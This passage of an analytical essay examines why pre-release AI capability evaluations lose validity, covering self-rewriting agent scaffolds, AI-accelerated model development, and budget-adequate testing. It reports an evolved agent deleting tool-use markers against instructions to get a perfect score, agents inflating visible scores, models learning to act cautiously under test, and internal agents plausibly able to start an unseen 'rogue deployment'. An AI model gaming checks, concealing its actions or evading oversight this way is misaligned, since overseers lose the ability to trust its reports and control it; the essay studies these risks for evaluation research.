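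A test before release samples only the system's first state, z0. Using independent runs, the usual way to make a test rigorous, doesn't help, because the evaluator has to clear the system's memory before each run, which also deletes whatever it learned in the previous one. Three thousand failures by a freshly reset system put a tight bound on its success rate in z0 but no bound on its success rate after a month of work.

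Learning within a session poses the least difficulty for the fifth premise, because a long test run already includes it. The main difficulty comes from changes to the system's stores and parameters.

Changing a system can also make it less capable. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), a benchmark that adds tools, skills and helper agents to a system in stages, found that some additions made systems forget how to do earlier tasks. A negative result stops holding only if the dangerous ability rises by more than the margin. But that ability can rise unintentionally. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a coding system that becomes fluent in exploit techniques by helping a security researcher with legitimate work.

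### The argument that evaluations expire

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that it has only a limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities. Over the next six months, it picks up techniques from the security researchers it works with, until the evaluators' report no longer describes the model in use.

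Barez says that the evaluation of a system that changes after testing has a half-life. The term suggests steady decay at a known rate, but nobody has measured a rate, and a system might stay the same for months and then change in a day.

CodeBot could drift in two other ways. Users who push back against refusals could teach it to refuse less often, which would change its behaviour without adding capabilities, so the capability result would still hold. It could also learn to recognise tests and act more cautiously in them, which would make later tests of both its behaviour and its capabilities less reliable. Testing more often would only partly help, because CodeBot would also learn from the tests.

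Barez distinguishes memory and document retrieval from continual learning, arguing that a developer can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to worry more about weights when a system needs repair. It matters less for a negative result, which depends only on what the system can do, because a stored script can also change what the system can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, do count memory and document stores as continual learning.

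In January 2026 Barez conceded that continual learning at scale hadn't arrived for frontier models and was probably still some way off. Pacchiardi and colleagues, writing in about May, still describe changes to weights after release as a subject of research. The later experiments described below don't affect this, because none of them updates the working model's weights. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if this changed, because developers disclose little about how often they update their models. But as far as the public record shows, Barez's concession still holds for weights. It never applied to stored memory, which is already widely used, or to scaffolds.

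### How an agent rewrites its own scaffold

A scaffold is ordinary software, so an agent that can program can edit its own. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a loop that does this. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with benchmark scores. Their loop starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and repeats five steps:

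1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have a model read the records of the parent's attempts at a task and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. Score the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on another 140 if it ranks among the best.
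5. Add the new agent to the archive if it works at all, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last step, keeping earlier agents in an archive, is unusual. It matters because a change that lowers the score may make a better one possible later. With the archive, the loop went from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people had checked for solvability. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, the loop reached 23%. The run with the archive took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same.

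The changes were the sort a human programmer would make. The agent learned to view part of a file rather than all of it, to replace a single passage, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used a simpler loop, in which the best agent so far always makes the next change. The agent's score on 50 problems from the same benchmark rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000. Scores on a 50-task test are noisy, and this one fell from 44% to 27% in one round before jumping to 53% in the next.

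Zhang and colleagues also tried their evolved agents with other models and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Loop ran on | Tested on | Model in use | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
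| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Every transfer improved scores, by 1.2 to 40.5 points. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, but the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

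### Stronger loops in 2026

Later loops differ mainly in what they may edit and how they select which changes to keep. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the agent also rewrite the procedure that generates its changes. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to AIDE, an agent that improves programs by repeated experiment. Their system, AIDE², proposed 99 rewrites of the agent in eight days and accepted seven. To be accepted, a new version had to beat the best one so far on data hidden from the agent being graded. Every version had the same budget per task, so a better score couldn't come from a larger budget.

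The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, the final version matched or beat the engineers' agent. One of these benchmarks tested weather forecasting, a field that none of the tasks in the loop covered.

The loop was less recursive than its name suggests, because the engineers' agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote agents that ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues separately tested whether an evolved agent would do the rewriting better. Over three runs each, the evolved agent reached an average grade of 0.780 and the engineers' agent 0.782, a result they call inconclusive.

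The Darwin Gödel Machine gives a little more support to the idea that recursion helps. Its score rose from 20% to 50% when the improved agents made further changes, but only to 39% when the original agent made all of them. So 19 of the 30 points came without any improvement in the agent doing the rewriting, and the full version cost more than twice as much to run.

*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, December 2026) presents a method for finding advice that carries over to new tasks. The method compares a successful and a failed run at the same task and writes a rule consisting of a trigger and a piece of guidance. One rule prompts the agent to recheck the requirements after its own tests have passed. The method then replays old runs and drops rules that would fire almost everywhere or mostly in runs that were going well. A separate review rejects any rule that depends on the solution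 to the original task.

Xia and colleagues derived the rules from 300 runs on 100 tasks and finalized them before testing on two other benchmarks. With the rules, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 73.2% to 76.4% on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, and from 89.9% to 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. GPT-6 Astra, with standard scaffolds, scored 74.0% on DeepSWE and 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Writing and selecting the rules for the DeepSWE result took 132.7 million tokens, excluding the 300 source runs. That is less than the total for three of AISI's 50-million-token hacking runs.

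The 95% confidence intervals for both gains include zero, but all twelve combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark improved, which would be surprising if the rules had no effect. An inexpensive change to the scaffold therefore seems able to make a model outperform an otherwise stronger one, at least on programming tasks.

### Finding ability and adding it

When a score rises, the loop may have found ability that the model had all along. In that case, the third or fourth premise failed, and the evaluator should have worked harder, because better elicitation before release would have revealed the ability. Or the loop may have added ability that the model didn't have before release, which even a perfect test at the time would have missed.

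The Darwin Gödel Machine mostly found ability the model already had. OpenHands, a human-built scaffold for the same Claude model, solved 51% of the same 200 tasks. An evaluator using OpenHands would have seen on the first day the performance that the loop took two weeks and $22,000 to reach. The original scaffold was clearly limiting models' performance, since the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better in it than its predecessor.

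In tests of the Self-Improving Coding Agent, Robeyns and colleagues stopped each attempt after five minutes, which they acknowledge probably lowered the starting score. Many of the early gains came from editing files faster, so a longer time limit might have produced some of them without the agent rewriting its own code.

A fair comparison gives the original system the same compute as the loop. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. With similar budgets and feedback, rewriting the scaffold did no better than simple ways of spending more compute on the tasks themselves. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out, scaffolds evolved for the particular task beat the search baseline by 80%. One plausible reason is that knowledge of a game's rules helps in every later attempt,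 whereas a fresh attempt has to rediscover them.

Another control comes from *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots and similar systems. The evaluator withholds what the system has acquired, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much performance drops. This is easy if the system keeps its knowledge in files, code or prompts, but much harder if the knowledge is in the weights. The control shows whether the acquired knowledge matters, but not whether the original system could have worked it out with more time.

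AIDE² falls in between. In the weather task, the evolved agents arrived at nearly the same improvement in all three runs, while the original agent found a comparable one in at most one run. If the original agent did find one, the loop made an existing ability reliable, and an evaluator could have seen that ability with enough runs. The rewrites also include work by a stronger model, which is outside help from the perspective of someone testing the Gemini-based agent alone.

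### A tool that one run cannot produce

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) describes an agent that writes and saves a script for running tests in isolation. In later rounds, the script lets the agent check changes that it couldn't check before, so it can complete work it previously couldn't, even though its weights don't change.

Whether an agent that writes itself a tool has gained an ability depends on what went into the tool. Suppose a hacking tool takes 60 million tokens to write, an attack with it takes another 30 million, and each run has a budget of 50 million. If the evaluator clears the agent's files after every run, the agent fails every time. If the files persist, the agent writes most of the tool in its first run, finishes it early in the second and has enough tokens left for the attack. Every later attack takes only 30 million. But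 a single run of 90 million tokens would also have succeeded, so the agent already had the ability, and the test missed it because the budget was too small.

If the tool instead depends on a thousand failed attempts against a real company's network, or on a document that an employee uploaded, the system has gained an ability from information outside the evaluator's laboratory. A longer run in the laboratory wouldn't produce the tool, because the laboratory doesn't contain that information. The evaluator could have supplied it in the test only by guessing beforehand what the system would come across.

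Luck can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent writes the tool in 2% of runs, succeeds in 40% of attacks when it has the tool, and never succeeds without it. If the evaluator resets the agent each time, it succeeds in 0.8% of runs, and a test of 100 runs has a 45% chance of showing no success. If the agent keeps its files, it has an 87% chance of writing the tool within 100 runs, and from then on it succeeds in 40% of attacks. If many users share those files, a tool written in one user's run is available to all of them.

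Live-SWE-agent is easier to evaluate because it builds tools while it works on a problem, so an ordinary test captures the gain from them. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that building tools raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 70.6% to 75.4%. The survey also reports an increase from 68.4% to 77.8% for MemCoder, whose memory draws on past changes to code. A test that started MemCoder with an empty memory could miss much of that gain.

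Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that auditors should watch the scaffold as well as the model. They say developers' safety policies already require testing with good scaffolds but mostly schedule new assessments around training events. An agent that rewrites its tools between assessments therefore doesn't trigger a new one.

They also propose an experiment to test whether scaffolds let a model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't. It would hold the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write tools and keep them. For each scaffold, they would measure the share of tasks solved by at least one of many attempts. If that share were the same for all four, testing the model alone would be enough. Nobody has yet reported running this experiment.

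### Whether the loops level off

Sceptics can point out that a loop with fixed weights must eventually stop improving. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If quality can't exceed 1 and starts at V0, and round t adds η_t, then

η_1 + η_2 + η_3 + … ≤ 1 − V0,

so the gains have to shrink towards zero. They assume further that each set of weights has its own ceiling, which no scaffold that the model could build will exceed.

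The theorem is correct but doesn't help a developer much, because it doesn't give the level at which improvement stops. If the loop levels off above the capability threshold, the negative result is still false. A model that can reach the threshold only with a scaffold nobody has written yet will test below it today, but the same weights may test above it next year.

The data on levelling off are also hard to interpret. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had two Claude models revise their solutions to 55 software problems over four rounds. The stronger model's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.029, but solved problems left no room for further gains, and the remaining problems were harder. In a separate comparison of real programming work, the amount of code changed fell during a session in much the same way for AI agents as for people working before AI tools existed. Neither analysis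 tested agents that rewrite their own scaffolds.

Robeyns and colleagues saw a loop stall more directly. Rewriting the scaffold brought little improvement on a mathematics competition and a set of hard science questions, where the underlying reasoning model already scored 87% and 79% by itself. Some changes may have made results worse by interrupting the model's own reasoning.

Xia and colleagues give a formula that explains why strong systems are hard to improve. If the original system solves a share p0 of the tasks, and a change rescues a share r of its failures and spoils a share q of its successes, the net gain is

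Δ = (1 − p0)r − p0q.

At p0 = 73.2%, a change that rescues 40% of failures and spoils 15% of successes leaves the system slightly worse off.

For a dangerous task that the system never completes, p0 is zero and the formula reduces to Δ = r. The system has no successes to lose, so the difficulty of improving a strong system offers no reassurance about a task it always fails. The obstacle to improvement is a lack of feedback. Xia and colleagues' method needs a successful run to compare with a failed one, and the Darwin Gödel Machine has no basis for favouring any agent if they all score zero. An attacker can get around this by scoring partial progress, as AISI does when it counts the steps of an attack, or by running the loop on easier tasks and hoping that the gains carry over.

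*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, suggests another limit. In its experiments, programming skill alone didn't predict how well a model improved its scaffold, because the model first had to work out why the current scaffold had failed. This should become less of a limit as models get better at diagnosing failures, so a self-improvement loop that stalls with this year's model may continue with a later one.

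### Overfitting and cheating

A loop may also overfit to its benchmark. When Xia and colleagues ran an earlier method, Meta-Harness, on their 100 tasks, the agent's score rose by 2.0 points on those tasks but fell by 4.1 on DeepSWE. Meta-Harness fixed about as many failures as their own method but turned many more successes into failures. Even their method made the agent worse on DeepSWE when it had only 25 or 50 tasks to learn from. Wang and colleagues likewise found that evolved scaffolds generalised only to a limited extent on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

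These results are a good reason to doubt that a loop has produced a generally more capable agent. They are less reassuring about misuse, because a scaffold overfitted to one particular system would suit someone who wants to break into that system, even if the agent got worse at everything else.

Cheating is a more serious problem, because it can damage the test as well as inflate the score. Zhang and colleagues ran their loop on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes claimed to have used a tool and made up the output. The scoring program detected this by looking for markers that the scaffold recorded whenever the model used a tool. One evolved agent actually reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after two changes by removing the markers, against instructions, so the program could no longer detect the fault.

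Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated less often when they could not read the scoring code, although the agent with the perfect score cheated without seeing it. Srikanth and colleagues also kept the deciding score hidden, then tested their agents on a different kind of task, writing faster code for AI chips. The original agent improved its visible score without a matching improvement in real use in 55% of cases. The final agent did so in 32%, although the loop had never selected for this reduction. In one task, the scoring program crashed whenever a single case failed, and the evolved agent repaired it instead of exploiting it.

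Self-improvement loops don't inevitably produce agents that cheat, but 32% is still a lot, and such an agent is a poor subject for the next test. The agent that removed the markers also removed the record its developers relied on to see which tools it used. If a self-modifying agent later fails a dangerous task, the evaluator has to check that the scaffold's logging and scoring still work before treating the failure as evidence.

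## Models that speed up the building of their successors

A developer that tests a model in January and plans the next test for July is assuming that nothing it builds in between will cross the capability threshold. This assumption is the sixth premise of the inability argument. Whether it holds depends on how far below the threshold the tested model was and how fast capabilities improve. That pace now depends partly on the models, because developers use them to build the next ones.

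### How long a margin lasts

Suppose that an ability doubles at regular intervals. If D is the doubling time and M is the threshold divided by the measured ability, the margin contains log2(M) doublings, and the negative result stays valid for

T = D × log2(M).

For example, a developer might set its hacking threshold at a time horizon of 8 hours and measure a model's horizon at 2 hours. The margin is fourfold, or two doublings. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that time horizons on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, the margin lasts 9.4 months. The Decoder reports much shorter doubling times from AISI's data for models released in the year before July 2026.

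| Trend | Doubling time | How long a fourfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 16 months |
| AISI's estimate of February 2026 (2.5 million tokens) | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| Models of the year to July 2026 (2.5 million tokens) | 67–91 days | 134–182 days |
| Models of the year to July 2026 (50 million tokens) | 40–50 days | 80–100 days |

AISI found the recent trend about 60% steeper at the larger token budget. Applying that 60% to the 4.7-month trend would give a validity of 5.9 months, but this is too long because the 4.7-month trend goes back to late 2024, and the past year's models have improved faster than that at both budgets.

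The formula also depends on an accurate starting measurement. With 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models' horizon was about 2 hours, but with 50 million it was about 14. A developer who set an 8-hour threshold and tested with the smaller budget would have calculated that the result was valid for several months, even though the model had already crossed the threshold at the larger budget. For a fourfold margin at 50 million tokens, the threshold would have to be 56 hours, 28 times the low-budget measurement.

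For a fixed testing schedule, the same formula gives the margin a developer needs as M = 2^(interval/D). With tests every six months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, a margin of 2.4 times is enough. With a doubling time of 40 to 50 days, it must be 12 to 23 times.

AISI describes its exponential fit as an imperfect model and not a prediction. Leaving out any one AI model moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which changes how long a fourfold margin stays valid by about a month either way. A more serious problem is that the tests are becoming too easy. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all six every time, even with the low budget. When a model succeeds at the longest tasks available, an evaluator can't tell how far it is from a higher threshold.

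Progress can also come in jumps. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later a newer one, which became the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that re-evaluates only when it releases a new model would miss a jump like this.

METR once gave a negative result an explicit period of this kind. In its late-2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated its time horizon trend aggressively over the next six months and concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held, though it could not rule out a break in the trend from, for example, an algorithmic breakthrough. The model's horizon was about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Mythos Preview, which came out within the six months, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, or at least six times as long. A developer relying on a fourfold margin in time horizon would therefore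 have lost it before the period ended. METR may still have been right about the risk, because a 16-hour horizon on software tasks is not in itself a catastrophe.

### What OpenAI's training record measures

Developers have begun to publish internal data that might show changes of pace earlier than tests do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in pretraining, the first stage of training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next in a text kept out of training. A lower number means better prediction.

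*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) plots the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's own codebase and fits two straight lines. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

However, log-perplexity doesn't track ability closely enough for a developer to schedule tests by it alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models became far more capable in those years, mainly through the later stages of training and the move to models that reason step by step. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own pretraining curve, notes that the measure doesn't depend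 on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

Two indices of what finished models can do show no break matching the recent one in OpenAI's record. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is also partly an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the sample of text was small.

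Even if the break is real, AI assistance may not have caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, from about March 2026, applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the rapid fall should slow once the company has caught up. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation.

### What Anthropic measured

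Anthropic's evidence is more direct because it concerns the work of building models. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 with data up to May, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Several other measures also rose, but each has a limitation.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Limitation |
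|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Counts lines, not their value |
| Staff estimates of their own output (130 people, March 2026) | Median of 4 times what they would produce without AI | People tend to overestimate this gain |
| Speeding up a program that trains a small model | About 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the original program was |
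| Suggesting the next step where a researcher had taken a detour (129 cases) | Better than the human's choice in 51% of cases with Claude Opus 4.5, 64% with Mythos Preview | About 20% in other cases, where the human's choice had been good |

Anthropic acknowledges all four limitations. The speed test is the best comparison between models, since the task stays the same and a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. But Anthropic warns against treating the result as a speedup of real training. The comparison of research decisions is weaker evidence, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong and used a Claude model as the judge.

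Claude agents also researched whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

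None of these measures shows how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. To find out, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Growth in training compute did not explain the increase, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

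The uncertainty is large. The pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

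Even the lower estimates imply that a negative result would last for less time. A margin that would have lasted 9.4 months would last 6.7 months if progress in hacking became 1.4 times as fast, and 4.7 months if it became twice as fast.

### Whether the gains compound

If the faster pace came from a single improvement, the developer can measure the new doubling time and keep using the formula. But if each better model speeds up work on the next, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the developer's latest estimate of it will always be too long.

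*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model, shows how large the error could be. It measures capability on a scale F from 0, an AI that can automate coding, to 1, a much more advanced AI with which research goes ten times as fast for the same compute. Capability rises at the rate

θ · e^(ρF) · x^ε,

where x is the compute spent on research, θ is a constant, and ρ sets how strongly better models speed up research. The exponent ε is 1/2, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. Total compute doubles every six months. With these settings, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

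More compute alone would cause some of this acceleration. If better models did not speed up research at all, and the first half still took 15 months, the second half would take about 8. Compounding accounts for the rest, but the model assumes that gains compound, so these figures are not evidence that they do. They show that a developer could watch progress for more than a year and still badly overestimate the time left.

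In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist questions whether AI assistance caused Anthropic's recent speed-up. The post compares the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then held steady. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's jump, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's jump may therefore also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. The leading models are also not improving at four times the original pace, as they should be if AI assistance had added a second doubling.

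An analysis by Epoch AI offers some support for this view. Around the time reasoning models arrived, progress accelerated on other measures but not on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One explanation Epoch AI considers is that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task. If so, the acceleration reflects a change in training methods more than a general speedup in research.

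METR partly agrees. It found that other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, when Anthropic's jump began, and it credits AI assistance mainly for the current acceleration. The data so far are inconclusive, because one doubling looks much the same whether it is a single jump or the start of a series. A further increase in pace during 2027, without another change in training methods, would be evidence of compounding, but developers deciding now when to test again don't have that evidence.

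Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop with three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first link. They support the second less, since experiments also need chips. A doubled pace is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute would prevent any large speedup, but compute could still become a limit later. On the third link, the introduction of reinforcement learning showed that a given amount of research could yield more progress than he had expected. Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but that an explosive acceleration afterwards is far from inevitable.

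Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why a shortage of compute or human attention could matter so much. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

times as fast. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast. The whole job is then only 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would raise this to no more than 5. Anthropic has already run into such a limit, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

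If AI takes over 95% of the work, the maximum speedup rises from 5 times to 20 times. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. Choosing what to work on is still mainly a human strength. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders most need to check this part of the argument, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

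### Why the ability to do AI research is a special case

In the formula T = D × log2(M), a test of hacking or biology gives the developer an estimate of M, the margin in that field. A test of AI research ability helps the developer estimate D, the doubling time, in every field. So if a model is good at AI research, all the developer's other negative results stay valid for less time, even though those tests haven't changed.

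A model can fail every hacking and biology test and still help build a successor that passes them. Most safeguards against misuse don't help here. The developer's own staff are asking the model to do this work, so there is no dangerous request to refuse and no attacker to block.

The harm also doesn't require a model that can do research by itself. Agents working alone made only modest progress in METR's NanoGPT tests of July 2026, yet a few months later METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. The findings concern different tasks and partly different models, but they are consistent, because Anthropic's researchers choose the research direction and use agents for the rest of the work.

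Testing the combined effect of people and models is much harder than testing an agent. The evaluator would need to know how fast the company would have progressed without AI, and no company will stop using AI for a year to provide that comparison. Evaluators use staff surveys and benchmark trends instead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure even in public models.

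### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Under its earlier rule, the company could clear a model by showing that it hadn't reached a lower checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This early-warning test works only while new models still fail it. Anthropic reports that, at a 50% success rate, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks a year later. The two-to-eight-hour checkpoint was therefore of little use for clearing a model like Opus 4.6.

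Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report therefore argued more directly that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. According to METR, this argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model.

METR (2026) reviewed the report and found this evidence inadequate. The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that a model could substantially accelerate AI research before being able to fully automate it. This omission is serious because even a partial speedup would shorten the time for which every other test remains valid.

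METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model. METR's own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating any of them. Without this later evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. The lack of public reports is a particularly weak negative result, because a speedup of AI research would appear first inside the company.

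By August, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nonetheless agrees with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's Ajeya Cotra goes further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looks as though the company has crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

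A model that has crossed the threshold may still pose a low risk of catastrophe, but its developer can no longer cite the model's inability as the reason. The developer has to explain why a model that can accelerate AI research is safe to use, and the model's failure on a test can't show that.

### Use inside the company before release

A model may already have accelerated research by the time it is tested at release. In March 2026, Anthropic asked its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was four times as much. Anthropic released the model in April, according to McFadyen and colleagues. Even if the staff greatly overestimated the gain, they had been using the model in their work before outsiders could get it.

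A delay like this uses up part of the margin. If a developer's released model has a fourfold margin that should last 80 to 100 days, but its strongest internal model is already 60 days ahead, the developer has only 20 to 40 days before an internal model crosses the threshold. Even a careful test of the released model would not reveal this.

Outsiders who track only released models may also underestimate the pace. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. He thinks one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and that the underlying trend didn't change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out an unreleased internal model in OpenAI's pretraining record when they fitted their lines.

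Internal models can also cause harm in ways other than speeding up research. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without humans knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). Such a deployment could start before anyone tests the model for release.

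## How evaluators can make a negative result informative

Developers could test internal models before their staff start using them, but testing early does not make up for using too few tokens or runs. Evaluators can strengthen five of the six premises of the inability argument: those on trials, compute, elicitation, identity and time. Better testing does much less for the remaining premise, that the tasks cover every route to the harm, because someone has to think of a route before it can be tested.

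### Finding a large enough budget

An evaluator can support the third premise, on compute, by raising the budget until the capability curve flattens and publishing the curve instead of a single score. AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the share of tasks a model can solve has stopped rising with more compute. A failure below that budget may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

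Buchanan and colleagues saw curves flatten in this way on Terminal-Bench for three small open models, two from the Qwen 3.5 family and one from Gemma 4. The models solved many tasks as the budget grew, but their scores then levelled off while still low. Their remaining failures are fairly good evidence of a real limit, at least with that scaffold.

Evaluators can draw the curve of performance against budget from one set of long runs. Kassianik and colleagues consider this the most credible way to compare budgets, because the model, the benchmark and the record of the run stay the same. But it can't show what would have happened above the runs' budget cap. In their hacking test, DeepSeek v4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from extra budget, though its runs had a low cap from the start, so there was little high-budget work to examine.

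Showing that a curve is flat also requires enough data. *BudgetBench* (2026), a protocol for testing agents' memory at different budgets, recommends deciding in advance how small a difference counts as no difference, then using an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out anything larger. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the spending cap in their defence test, the score rose by 0.9 points, with an uncertainty interval from −4.9 to +6.9. The gain is not statistically significant, but an evaluator who had set a margin of 2 points could not call the curve flat.

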